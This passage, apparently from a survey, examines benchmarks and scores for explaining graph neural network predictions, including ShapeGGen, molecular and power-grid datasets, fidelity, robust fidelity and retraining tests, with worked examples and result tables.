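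A prediction for a node in a BA-Shapes house can have several valid explanations, since the house's square or triangle alone is often enough. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* also compared the entropy of the network's output for different inputs, where lower entropy means a more confident prediction. For top nodes, the entropy was 1.21 with the house and 1.25 with only the target node, so the ground-truth explanation hardly increased confidence. For shoulder nodes, the entropy was 0.93 with the entire neighbourhood, slightly lower than the 0.96 with the house.

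In most of the older datasets, the motif surrounds the target node, so a trivial method can recover the answer by marking whatever is nearby. Personalized PageRank does roughly this, ranking nodes by how often a random walk visits them when it keeps returning to the target. It doesn't use the trained network, yet *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that it performed best on synthetic benchmarks.

### How ShapeGGen builds a graph

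ShapeGGen, the generator in GraphXAI, produces one large graph for node classification. With the settings of the main dataset, SG-BASE, it works as follows:

1. Create 1,200 separate houses.
2. Attach new nodes to each house one at a time, favouring house nodes that already have many edges, until the group has about 11 nodes.
3. Add edges between groups, rejecting any edge that would give a node more than two motifs in its direct neighbourhood.
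4. Keep the largest connected piece and label each node by whether one or two motifs reach its direct neighbours.

In ShapeGGen, every node has at least one house motif nearby, so the network cannot determine a node's class just by finding a house. It has to distinguish one house from two, and the known answer contains all the houses in range. This makes the answer harder to guess than in BA-Shapes. ShapeGGen also supplies answers for nodes, edges and features, so it can score explainers that return different kinds of mask.

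Agarwal and colleagues state that the design rules out redundant answers, weak networks and trivial explanations, but their description leaves some room for doubt. A node's label depends only on motifs that touch its direct neighbours, but the known answer marks every motif node within three hops, the reach of the three-layer networks they used. A motif three hops away can therefore count as part of the answer without affecting the label. A network may also be able to recognise a house motif from only part of it. The results tables do not include the networks' accuracy, which a reader would need to rule out weak networks.

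Four of the 11 node features correlate with the label, so the network could also use them to predict the right class. It seems to have relied on them little, because keeping only a random quarter of the features hardly changed its output.

### The accuracy and unfaithfulness scores

GraphXAI's accuracy score, graph explanation accuracy (GEA), is the Jaccard similarity between the explainer's hard mask and the known answer:

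JAC = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

TP counts the elements that both contain, FP those that only the explainer marked, and FN those that it missed. In the ten-edge graph, an explainer that picks edges 1, 2 and 7 shares two edges with the triangle. It has one wrong edge and misses edge 3, so it scores 2/4. Where a graph has several valid answers, GEA takes the best match:

GEA = max JAC(answer, explanation), over all valid answers.

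Suppose a molecule has two benzene rings and either counts as a correct answer. An explainer that marks exactly one ring scores 1. If the list of correct answers contains only single rings, an explainer that marks both scores 6/12, because the second ring counts as six wrong atoms. The score therefore depends on whether the benchmarker has listed every correct answer.

The other main score, graph explanation faithfulness (GEF), needs no known answer. It compares the network's class probabilities on the original input, p, with those on an input that keeps only the marked elements, q:

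GEF = 1 − exp(−KL(p‖q)), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Despite its name, GEF measures unfaithfulness, so lower is better. If the probabilities go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, GEF is 0.20. If they reverse to 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.83. GEF also rises when an explanation makes the network more confident in the same class. A change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.27, which is worse than the 0.20 for the equivalent drop in confidence.

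### GraphXAI's results on artificial graphs

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, PGMExplainer and four gradient methods (Grad, GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients). They explained the predictions of a GIN and a GCN, and kept the top 25% of nodes, edges or features from each explanation. The table gives part of the results for SG-BASE.

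| Explainer | Node accuracy (GIN) | Node unfaithfulness (GIN) | Edge accuracy | Edge unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.135 | 0.419 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.152 | 0.302 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.271 | 0.548 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.452 | – | – |
| Grad | 0.193 | 0.392 | – | – |

SubgraphX has the best node masks for both accuracy and faithfulness. Agarwal and colleagues report that it was 146% more accurate and 65% less unfaithful than the other methods, averaged over several ShapeGGen datasets. For node masks on SG-BASE with the GIN alone, its leads were smaller, at about 92% and 50% respectively. GNNExplainer's node masks matched the known answer less often than random masks did.

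For edges, the most accurate explainer, SubgraphX, was also the least faithful to the network's output, scoring below random edges. PGExplainer was the most faithful but was less accurate than random edges. For features, no explainer did much better than chance. Grad had the highest accuracy, 0.306, against 0.281 for random features.

SubgraphX also has the best scores with the GCN, at 0.383 for node accuracy and 0.344 for unfaithfulness. The random baseline's accuracy falls from 0.148 with the GIN to 0.075 with the GCN, even though random masks do not depend on the network. The two sets of results may therefore differ in more than the architecture. For example, they may cover different nodes.

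Agarwal and colleagues also compared homophilic graphs, where neighbouring nodes have similar features, with heterophilic ones, where they differ. Explanations were 56% more faithful on the homophilic graphs. The two datasets have the same structure and settings apart from homophily, so the comparison isolates its effect fairly well. But Agarwal and colleagues note that low homophily can make GNNs less accurate, which may account for part of the difference.

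### Does the 25% cut penalise large motifs?

GraphXAI takes its top-25% cutoff from *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021), which applied it to features or edges on nine real datasets with no planted answer. When the answer is a planted motif, keeping a fixed share limits the accuracy an explainer can reach. SG-BASE has 13,150 nodes, of which about 6,000, or 46%, belong to houses. If the share is similar within each node's neighbourhood, an explainer that keeps 25% of the nodes can reach at most 0.25/0.46, or about 0.55, even if every node it keeps is correct. SubgraphX's score of 0.324 looks better compared with a maximum of 0.55 than with a maximum of 1.

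The dataset with small motifs, SG-SMALLEX, has 1,300 triangles among 15,505 nodes. Triangle nodes make up 25% of the graph, so the cutoff matches the size of the correct explanation almost exactly, and the highest possible score is close to 1.

These ceilings are estimates because motif nodes can make up a different share of the nodes within three hops of a target than of the whole graph. With a share of 46%, random masks should have an accuracy of about 0.19, but the reported accuracy is 0.148, which suggests that the real share is lower and the ceiling higher.

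Agarwal and colleagues conclude that current explainers fail on large ground-truth explanations. They base this on unfaithfulness, not accuracy, reporting that explanations were 60% less unfaithful for triangles than for houses. The cut could produce some of this difference without any fault in the explainers. A perfect ranking of the nodes keeps all the triangle nodes, but at a share of 46% it has to drop nearly half of the house nodes, and their absence may change the network's output.

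Scoring the known answer, both in full and cut to 25%, would show how much of the gap comes from the cut. GraphXAI's results include no such baseline. The two datasets also differ in group size, number of motifs, class balance and how strongly the features separate the classes. The reported average unfaithfulness for houses, 0.75, is hard to reconcile with the main results. In those results, the eight explainers' node masks average 0.48 with the GIN and 0.58 with the GCN on the same dataset. The finding that explainers do worse on larger motifs may be right, but this experiment does not isolate motif size as the cause.

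Very small graphs have the same problem. If a graph has ten edges and the program rounds a quarter of them, 2.5, down to two, no explainer can score above 2/3 on the triangle, which has three edges.

### Fairness

ShapeGGen can add a protected feature, a stand-in for an attribute such as gender or race, and control how strongly it correlates with the label. GraphXAI then flips this feature and measures the cosine distance between the explanations before and after. The explanation should change if the feature correlates strongly with the label and stay the same if the two are uncorrelated.

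On SG-BASE, where there is no correlation, PGExplainer's node masks had a distance of 0.009 and GradCAM's 0.010, compared with 0.241 for SubgraphX and 0.233 for GNNExplainer. On the dataset with a correlation, most explainers changed their output too little. PGMExplainer did best there, but its distance on SG-BASE was 0.791, close to the 0.763 of random masks. It may return different explanations whenever the input changes, which would look like sensitivity to unfairness. An explainer that always returned the same mask would get a perfect score on SG-BASE, so the results on the two datasets are informative only when read together.

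A separate group fairness score compares the gap between groups in the network's predictions on the full input with the gap on the explanation alone. On SG-BASE with the GIN, random node masks scored 0.023 and the best explainer, GradCAM, scored 0.020. The difference is only 0.003, so it is hard to tell good explainers from random ones with this score.

### Molecules in GraphXAI

GraphXAI also includes molecular datasets whose known answers come from chemistry. For MUTAG, Agarwal and colleagues reduced 4,337 molecules to the 1,768 whose labels match the presence or absence of chosen toxic groups, such as NO₂. Benzene has 12,000 molecules, labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring. Fluoride-Carbonyl has 8,671 molecules, and its positive examples contain both a fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen). The table gives the accuracy scores.

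| Explainer | MUTAG | Benzene | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.044 | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.031 | 0.129 | 0.094 |
| PGExplainer | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.079 |
| SubgraphX | 0.039 | 0.371 | 0.008 |
| GradCAM | 0.085 | 0.291 | 0.005 |
| Grad | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.132 |

SubgraphX ranks first on Benzene but scores far below chance on Fluoride-Carbonyl. Its restriction to connected subgraphs may partly explain this, since a benzene ring is connected but the two groups in Fluoride-Carbonyl can be far apart. It cannot be the whole explanation, because GradCAM has no such restriction and its score drops sharply in the same way.

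Integrated Gradients was the most faithful method on all three datasets, but its accuracy on Benzene was 0.044, less than half that of random masks. SubgraphX gave the most accurate explanations on Benzene, but their unfaithfulness score, 0.513, was the same as that of random masks. The ranking of methods therefore changes between SG-BASE and molecules, and between accuracy and faithfulness.

### B-XAIC: seven chemical tasks

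Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, offer a larger molecular benchmark. They drew 50,000 molecules with an average size of about 35 from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and defined seven yes-or-no tasks:

- three that ask whether the molecule contains boron, phosphorus or any halogen;
- indole, which asks whether it contains a particular pair of fused rings;
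- PAINS, which covers a list of structures that often cause false positives in drug screening;
- two about rings, asking whether there are more than four and whether any has more than six atoms.

A program can compute both the label and the responsible atoms and bonds from the molecule's structure, so the labels contain no experimental error.

The benchmark separates molecules that contain the pattern from those that don't, while most other benchmarks mix the two. When the pattern is present, the explainer should rank its atoms or bonds above the rest, and the score is the AUROC. When the pattern is absent and no part of the molecule matters more than any other, the correct explanation is empty. Proszewska and colleagues object that keeping the top-ranked elements forces an explainer to highlight something even then, so they give a score of 1 if no importance weight is an outlier and 0 otherwise.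 An outlier is a weight that lies above or below the middle half of the weights by more than 1.5 times the spread of that half (the interquartile range).

The study tested nine explainers, not including SubgraphX, on GCN, GAT and GIN networks and on ProtGNN, a self-interpretable model. Most of the analysis concerns the GIN, the most accurate network. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 98% on five tasks and about 93% on the other two, PAINS and large rings, although the paper's discussion section gives it as above 98% on all seven. The table gives the GIN results averaged over the tasks. The last row is calculated for a mask with the same weight everywhere.

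| Explainer | Atoms, pattern absent | Atoms, pattern present | Bonds, pattern absent | Bonds, pattern present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Uniform mask | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Gradient methods were best at finding the relevant atoms, but they often highlighted something even in molecules that lacked the target pattern. GNNExplainer did better on molecules without the pattern and barely beat guessing on those with it. PGExplainer ranked the relevant bonds below the others more often than not.

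Proszewska and colleagues also rank the methods by the average of the two scores, but this average is misleading. A uniform mask gets 0.75, while the best scores among the combinations of network and explainer they tested were 0.69 for atoms and 0.68 for bonds. Random weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1 would do nearly as well as a uniform mask, because they rarely produce outliers. The two scores should therefore be reported separately, and GNNExplainer's lead on molecules without the pattern is weak evidence that it recognises the absence of a pattern.

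B-XAIC nonetheless confirms, on a larger and more varied set of molecules, GraphXAI's finding that explainers often miss simple known patterns. It also supports the warning about weak networks, because on the harder tasks, particularly PAINS, explanations matched the chemistry better when the network was more accurate.

### PowerGraph: lines that fail in a blackout

*PowerGraph* (Varbella, Amara and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to electrical grids. Nodes are connection points, edges are power lines and transformers, and the input describes the grid's state with one or more lines already out. A physical simulation determines whether further lines trip and whether customers lose power. If both happen, the known answer is the lines that tripped.

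There are 3,416 usable graphs for IEEE24, 2,236 for the UK grid, 154 for IEEE39 and 11 for IEEE118. No explainer found the tripped lines on IEEE39 or IEEE118. GSAT, which learns to select edges during training, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of tripped lines and other lines classified correctly) of 0.9 on IEEE24 and almost 0.8 on the UK grid. On the same two grids, GradCAM and Occlusion, which removes inputs one at a time, found a few of the tripped lines. The comparison also included GNNExplainer and SubgraphX.

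Varbella and colleagues then scored the true answer, the set of tripped lines, as if an explainer had produced it. Removing these lines barely affected the graph neural network's predictions for IEEE39 and IEEE118, and affected them only slightly for the UK grid. Saliency and Integrated Gradients, two of the most faithful methods, marked none of the tripped lines.

This is less surprising because the known answer in PowerGraph is the set of lines that trip after the moment the input describes. Those lines are part of the outcome the graph neural network predicts, and the causes may lie in the loads and flows elsewhere in the grid. PowerGraph's labels, which cover two grids, are therefore usable for testing whether an explainer finds the lines that will fail, but poor for testing whether it describes the graph neural network correctly.

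### When the network has learned another rule

The PowerGraph result illustrates the objection raised earlier with the ten-edge graph, that a network may predict the labels using a different rule from the one that produced them. Rathee and colleagues raise the same objection.

The most direct evidence comes from planted motifs. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three kinds of network on four synthetic datasets, and all three reached 100% accuracy on every dataset. They also found that average node degree alone separates the classes in three of the datasets. In BA-2Motifs, a house has one more edge than a five-node ring, so the average degree is 2.08 for graphs with a house and 2.00 for graphs with a ring. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly without recognising a house.

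On BA-2Motifs, a graph echo state network, which applies the same untrained layer repeatedly, seems to have relied on high-degree nodes rather than the planted motif. The explainer CAM had an AUROC of 0.769 for this network when scored against the motif and 1.0 when scored against the high-degree nodes. For a graph isomorphism network (GIN), CAM's AUROC was 0.911 against the motif and 0.812 against the high-degree nodes, which suggests that the GIN relied more on the motif.

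This method is partly circular because it uses explainers to find out what the network learned and then uses the result to judge explainers. The explainers also disagree. On a dataset with planted grids, CAM's scores for the GIN are higher for the grid (0.954) than for degree (0.822), while those of Integrated Gradients are higher for degree (1.0) than for the grid (0.863). Fontanesi and colleagues attribute the Integrated Gradients result to the uninformative node features in these datasets. The degrees alone are enough to establish that two rules exist, but it is less certain which one the GIN learned.

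One reply to the objection is to explain only very accurate networks. Proszewska and colleagues argue that their GIN probably relies on the right chemistry because its scores are near-perfect, though they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee it. High accuracy rules out networks that have learned nothing useful. But Fontanesi and colleagues found a shortcut despite perfect accuracy in their experiments, so accuracy alone cannot show that a network uses the right evidence.

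*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022), which introduced CF², ranked explainers both by known answers and by the network's behaviour. The two rankings were strongly and positively correlated on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of mutagenic molecules, which suggests that the distinction between them may matter little in practice. However, GraphXAI's edge results and PowerGraph suggest otherwise, so agreement on those three datasets is not a reason to expect it elsewhere.

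A benchmarker can also test the known answer before using it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes a motif search, which feeds several candidate patterns to the trained network and takes as the answer the one that produces the most confident correct prediction. This fits the answer to the particular network, but it takes extra computation and can only find patterns among the candidates. *GInX-Eval* (2023) scores the known answer and its inverse alongside the explainers, as PowerGraph later did with its tripped lines. If the known answer does badly on a test of the network's behaviour, a low match with it is weak evidence about an explainer's quality.

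Better datasets can remove the degree shortcut. In HouseColors, the fourth dataset of Fontanesi and colleagues, the task is to tell whether a graph contains a green house or a blue one, and the average degrees of the two classes cover the same range. CAM and Integrated Gradients matched the planted answer with an AUROC of at least 0.947 for all three networks. For the GIN, GNNExplainer scored 0.517, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.994. Because the dataset removes the degree shortcut and two other methods found the house, this low score is much stronger evidence against GNNExplainer than a low score on BA-2Motifs would be.

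## Scoring explanations by removing and keeping edges

Most real graphs have no known correct explanation, so benchmarks also score explanations using the network's predictions. Fidelity+ measures how often the prediction changes when the edges marked by the explanation are deleted, and Fidelity− measures how often it changes when only those edges are kept.

### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

Let G_i be one of N inputs, S_i its explanation, G_i \ S_i the input without the explanation, and Φ the class that the network predicts. In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues define

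Fidelity+ = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[Φ(G_i \ S_i) = Φ(G_i)]

Fidelity− = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[Φ(S_i) = Φ(G_i)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fidelity+ should be high and Fidelity− low. If deleting the explanation changes the prediction for 30 graphs out of 100, Fidelity+ is 0.3. If keeping only the explanation changes it for 10, Fidelity− is 0.1.

Suppose a network applies the triangle rule from the ten-edge graph exactly, on graphs of any size. Deleting edges 1, 2 and 3 turns its prediction negative, and keeping only those three leaves it positive, so the triangle gets the best possible result on both scores. But an explanation that marks all ten edges gets the same result. Fidelity comparisons are therefore fair only between explanations of similar size.

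Graphs without the triangle also limit the score. Deleting edges can't make them positive, so they add nothing to Fidelity+. If half the graphs in a test are negative, even a perfect explainer can't score above 0.5.

Some papers average the drop in a class's probability instead of counting changed predictions. If deleting the explanation lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 in a two-class network, the prediction stays the same, so only the probability version captures the drop of 0.40. The names of the scores also vary between papers. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) appears to swap the formulas for Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing numbers across papers.

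### The characterization score

An explanation is sufficient if the model makes the original prediction from it alone, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. Edge 1 of the triangle is necessary but not sufficient. If a molecule has two benzene rings and either one alone makes the prediction positive, each ring is sufficient but not necessary.

Amara and colleagues call an explanation that is both necessary and sufficient a characterization of the prediction, and they combine the two fidelity scores to measure it. They first replace Fidelity− with 1 − Fidelity−, so that higher is better for both. They then take the weighted harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal:

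C = (w₊ + w₋) / (w₊ / Fidelity+ + w₋ / (1 − Fidelity−)).

With equal weights, this becomes

C = 2 × Fidelity+ × (1 − Fidelity−) / (Fidelity+ + 1 − Fidelity−).

The score is the harmonic mean of Fidelity+, which measures necessity, and 1 − Fidelity−, which measures sufficiency. For a Fidelity+ of 0.3 and a Fidelity− of 0.1, it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.45. This is below the ordinary average of 0.60 because the harmonic mean is pulled toward the lower value, so high sufficiency can't make up for low necessity. Putting a weight of 0.8 on necessity lowers the same explainer's score to 0.35, while putting that weight on sufficiency raises it to 0.64.

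The whole score is 0 if either part is 0, which conflicts with the definition of a factual explanation as the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction. In the molecule with two rings, that subgraph is one ring. Deleting it leaves the other ring and the same prediction, so the smallest correct explanation scores 0. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves more generally that minimal explanations have a faithfulness of zero on some tasks. It defines faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, measured over randomly sampled changes to the graph. A faithful explanation by this definition has to include every possible cause of the prediction, and a method built to find the smallest explanation will not do that.

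### How GraphFramEx sets up its tests

Amara and colleagues built their suite around three choices:

- **What to explain.** The target is either the network's output or the true label, which they call the phenomenon. The formulas above are for the network's output.
- **Soft or hard masks.** The suite tests both, and makes a mask hard by setting every weight that is still positive after the cut to 1.
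- **How to cut the mask.** The suite can keep a fixed share of the edges, all edges above a threshold, or the k highest-scoring edges.

The benchmark uses the top-k rule so that the size of the explanation does not depend on the graph or the explainer. It tests values of k from 1 to 100, with 10 as the main setting because ten edges were judged enough to be informative and few enough for a person to read.

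The benchmark covers only node classification. It tests twelve methods, which are GNNExplainer, a basic version of GNNExplainer that scores only edges, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, PGM-Explainer, Occlusion, Saliency, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, and three baselines that don't use the trained network: random scores, distance from the target node, and personalized PageRank. Saliency, the simplest gradient method here, scores each node by the gradient of the output with respect to that node's features. When a method scores nodes, the benchmark gives each edge the average score of the two nodes it connects.

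The ten real datasets are three citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed), three sets of university web pages (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin), two Wikipedia networks (Chameleon and Squirrel), a network of Facebook pages and a network of film actors. They range from 183 to 22,470 nodes. Amara and colleagues also used five synthetic datasets with planted motifs, and a graph of eBay transactions. For each dataset, they trained a GCN, explained its predictions for 100 test nodes and averaged the results over five seeds.

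### Which explainers scored best

On the real datasets, Saliency had the highest average characterization score across both targets and both kinds of mask, and gradient methods as a group did better than perturbation methods. But Occlusion scored higher than Saliency on Wisconsin, Actor and Facebook when the target was the network's output. Occlusion was also better than Saliency at finding sufficient explanations, but worse at finding necessary ones.

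Amara and colleagues plot the scores of GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX without tabulating them, but they state that only Saliency, Distance and Occlusion had a Fidelity+ above 0.6 in any of the four settings. The characterization scores of the other nine methods are therefore at most 0.75, even with a perfect Fidelity−. They also provide a decision chart for choosing an explainer when k is 10. Depending on the setting, they recommend Saliency, Occlusion, Grad-CAM, PGM-Explainer or PageRank, but never GNNExplainer, PGExplainer or SubgraphX.

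Most explainers found sufficient explanations, with a Fidelity− close to 0, so they differed more in necessity, measured by Fidelity+. But removing ten edges takes away a much larger share of the evidence in some graphs than in others. Cora has about two edges per node and Squirrel about 42. A node in Squirrel may keep dozens of informative neighbours after losing ten edges, so a low Fidelity+ there does not mean the explainer chose poor edges.

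Kosan and colleagues found the same weakness in graph classification. GNNX-Bench measures necessity, which is Fidelity+ with the network's output as the target, for explanations of one to ten edges on six datasets. Necessity was generally low and rose as the explanations grew. It was lowest on the datasets with the largest graphs, Proteins and IMDB-B, which average 73 and 97 edges per graph. Kosan and colleagues note that low scores are expected because factual explainers are not designed to find edges whose removal changes the predicted class. The main measure for factual explainers in GNNX-Bench is sufficiency, which equals 1 − Fidelity−.

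The ranking changed completely on the synthetic graphs, where PageRank came first and Saliency was among the worst at recovering the planted motifs. All nodes in these datasets have the same features, so gradients with respect to features provide little information. Amara and colleagues conclude that results on these datasets are weak evidence of how explainers will perform on real graphs.

### GNNExplainer on eBay's fraud graph

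The eBay graph has about 289,000 nodes and 1.2 million edges. About 208,000 of the nodes are transactions, of which 3,081 are fraudulent, and each transaction has 114 features. The other nodes are entities such as buyer accounts, payment tokens, email addresses and shipping addresses, and their features are all zero. Each edge joins a transaction to an entity it used, so two transactions with the same shipping address both connect to that address's node.

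GNNExplainer was by far the best method here, and its explanations were both sufficient and necessary. Perturbation methods generally did better than gradient methods, the reverse of the result on the public datasets. Amara and colleagues attribute GNNExplainer's lead to its separate masks for edges and features, since both carry information about fraud. Saliency and Integrated Gradients instead derive their edge scores from their feature scores.

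The graph's structure puts Integrated Gradients at a serious disadvantage. The method compares each feature with a baseline of zero, so a feature that is already zero gets no importance. Entity nodes have only zero features, so they all score 0, and each edge's score depends only on the transaction at its other end. The edge from a transaction to its payment token therefore ties with the edge to its shipping address, even when only one of them is evidence of fraud.

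The result covers only frauds that the network caught. The network's reported accuracy is 0.953, with a precision of 0.566 and a recall of 0.70. These figures are consistent if precision and recall are averages over the two classes, which would mean the network caught about 44% of the frauds. The study does not show how well GNNExplainer would explain why the network missed the others.

### When the network's prediction is wrong

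Amara and colleagues scored explanations of correct and incorrect predictions separately on five of the real datasets. Explainers generally scored lower on the incorrect predictions, and only Saliency showed no drop. They argue that tests on inaccurate networks therefore favour gradient methods.

This affects the paper's own main ranking, because the GCN's accuracy averaged about 0.61 over the ten datasets. It was 0.93 on Facebook but only 0.38 on Squirrel and 0.29 on Actor. If the 100 explained nodes per dataset are typical, roughly four in ten of the predictions used to rank Saliency first were wrong.

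Part of the drop may come from the scoring formula. When the target is the true label y, and ŷ is the prediction on the full graph, Fidelity+ becomes

(1/N) Σ |1[ŷ_i = y_i] − 1[Φ(G_i \ S_i) = y_i]|.

For a wrong prediction, the first indicator is 0, so deleting the explanation counts as a change only if the new prediction is right. In Cora, which has seven classes, a wrong prediction can change to any of six others, and five of those changes are not counted. An explainer could find exactly the edges that caused the error and still get a low score. Using the network's output as the target avoids this problem.

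### Graphs unlike the training data

The main objection to fidelity is that a prediction may change only because the altered graph is unfamiliar to the network. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument in detail and tests a remedy.

One example uses a mutagenic molecule. The correct explanation is a small toxic group such as NO₂, which has two bonds, while molecules in the dataset average about 31 bonds. The test compares this explanation with a deliberately wrong one that differs from it by ten edges and contains no information about the label. The scores below use the probability version of fidelity.

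| Explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.619 | 0.627 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.697 | −0.030 |

The wrong explanation scores better on both measures. When only the correct group was kept, the network's probability for the right class fell by 0.627, probably because a fragment of two bonds looks nothing like a molecule.

The problem can arise even when the network makes no errors on normal graphs. In a theoretical example, Zheng and colleagues use dense random graphs, some of which contain a ring through all the nodes. The label is positive if the graph contains the ring and has at least a minimum number of edges, which nearly all the graphs do. With 100 nodes and half of all possible edges, a typical graph has about 2,500 edges, and the minimum is 1,250. The ring is the right explanation, but it has only 100 edges. A perfect classifier therefore classifies the ring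 alone as negative, so the ring scores no better on fidelity than an arbitrary half of the edges would.

They also checked for the shift in practice by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, on BA-2Motifs to represent each graph as a point in two dimensions. The points for the explanations and for the graphs left after deleting them were both clearly separated from the points for the original graphs.

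Later papers accept the objection but often still use fidelity, with caveats. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses the scores only to compare methods under the same procedure. It also leaves the edges in place and replaces the features of masked nodes with features from other nodes in the same graph, averaging over ten random draws. Using the same procedure doesn't fully solve the problem, because explainers that return differently shaped subgraphs can produce graphs that are unfamiliar to different degrees.

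### Robust fidelity

Zheng and colleagues propose changing only a small part of the graph at a time. Let P(y | G) be the probability that the network gives to the label y when its input is G. Their two measures are averages over the inputs and over random samples:

- Robust Fidelity+ is the average of P(y | G) − P(y | G′), where G′ is G after deleting each edge of the explanation with probability α₁.
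- Robust Fidelity− is the average of P(y | G) − P(y | G″), where G″ contains the whole explanation and each other edge with probability α₂.

These scores equal the ordinary ones when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and every explanation scores 0 when α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 because the graph never changes. Zheng and colleagues chose α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9 and drew 50 samples per graph, so a typical sample keeps about nine tenths of the edges that could have been removed.

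In the ten-edge example, the network again outputs a probability of 1 for the positive class if the triangle is intact and 0 otherwise. If the explanation is the triangle, the robust Fidelity+ is the chance of losing at least one of its three edges, which is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

| Marked edges | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (the triangle) | 1 | 0 | 0.271 | 0 |
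| 1, 2, 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.190 | 0.100 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.271 |
| All ten | 1 | 0 | 0.271 | 0 |

The robust scores give partial credit, whereas ordinary Fidelity+ gives the triangle the same score as edges 1, 2 and 7, and ordinary Fidelity− gives those edges the same score as three edges of the chain. But marking all ten edges still scores the same as marking only the triangle. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not solve this problem.

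The test of these measures started from explanations known to be correct and altered them by controlled amounts, removing up to 90% of the correct edges and adding up to 90% of the others. It used edit distance, the number of edges by which an altered explanation differs from the correct one, as the true measure of quality. It then calculated the Spearman correlation between each score and the edit distance, which is 1 if the two rank the explanations in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The correlation should be −1 for a good Fidelity+ and 1 for a good Fidelity−.

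| Network and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
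| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The robust measures rank the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. The ordinary measures do well on BA-2Motifs and on MUTAG with the GIN, but are nearly useless or misleading in most of the other cases.

With the GIN on Tree-Grid, every fidelity measure ranks the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN, which was designed for graph classification, generalises poorly on this task, but its test accuracy was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the GCN. The GIN may instead have learned a rule that doesn't depend on the whole grid, like the shortcuts Fontanesi and colleagues described. In that case, the scores would be correct even though they conflict with the planted answer. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because it relies on the assumption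 that each network uses the planted motif.

The correlations compare only explanations with the same share of wrong edges added, which avoids the problem that larger explanations get higher fidelity scores. The test used damaged versions of the correct explanations instead of the output of real explainers, so it doesn't show whether GraphFramEx's ranking would change under robust fidelity.

The sampling rates need to be chosen carefully, because as α₁ rises, the altered graphs become less like the training graphs and the correlation weakens. On Tree-Cycles with the GCN, it changes sign once α₁ exceeds 0.2. But a low α₁ is a problem for very small explanations. If an explanation has two edges and α₁ = 0.1, 81% of the samples delete neither, so the score depends on the other 19%. The robust measures also took 4 to 17 times as long to compute as the ordinary ones, although Zheng and colleagues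 found that 10 samples gave much the same averages as 100.

### Retraining the network

Another response is to train a network on the altered graphs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. The method comes from image classification, where RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) deletes the pixels that an explainer marks as important, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how much accuracy drops. GInX-Eval applies the same idea to graphs.

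Kosan and colleagues include two tests of this kind in GNNX-Bench. Reproducibility+ is the accuracy of a network retrained on the explanations alone, divided by the accuracy of the original network. Reproducibility− is the same ratio for a network retrained on the graphs left after deleting the explanations. If the explanations contained all the useful information, Reproducibility+ would be close to 1, and the network retrained for Reproducibility− would do no better than guessing.

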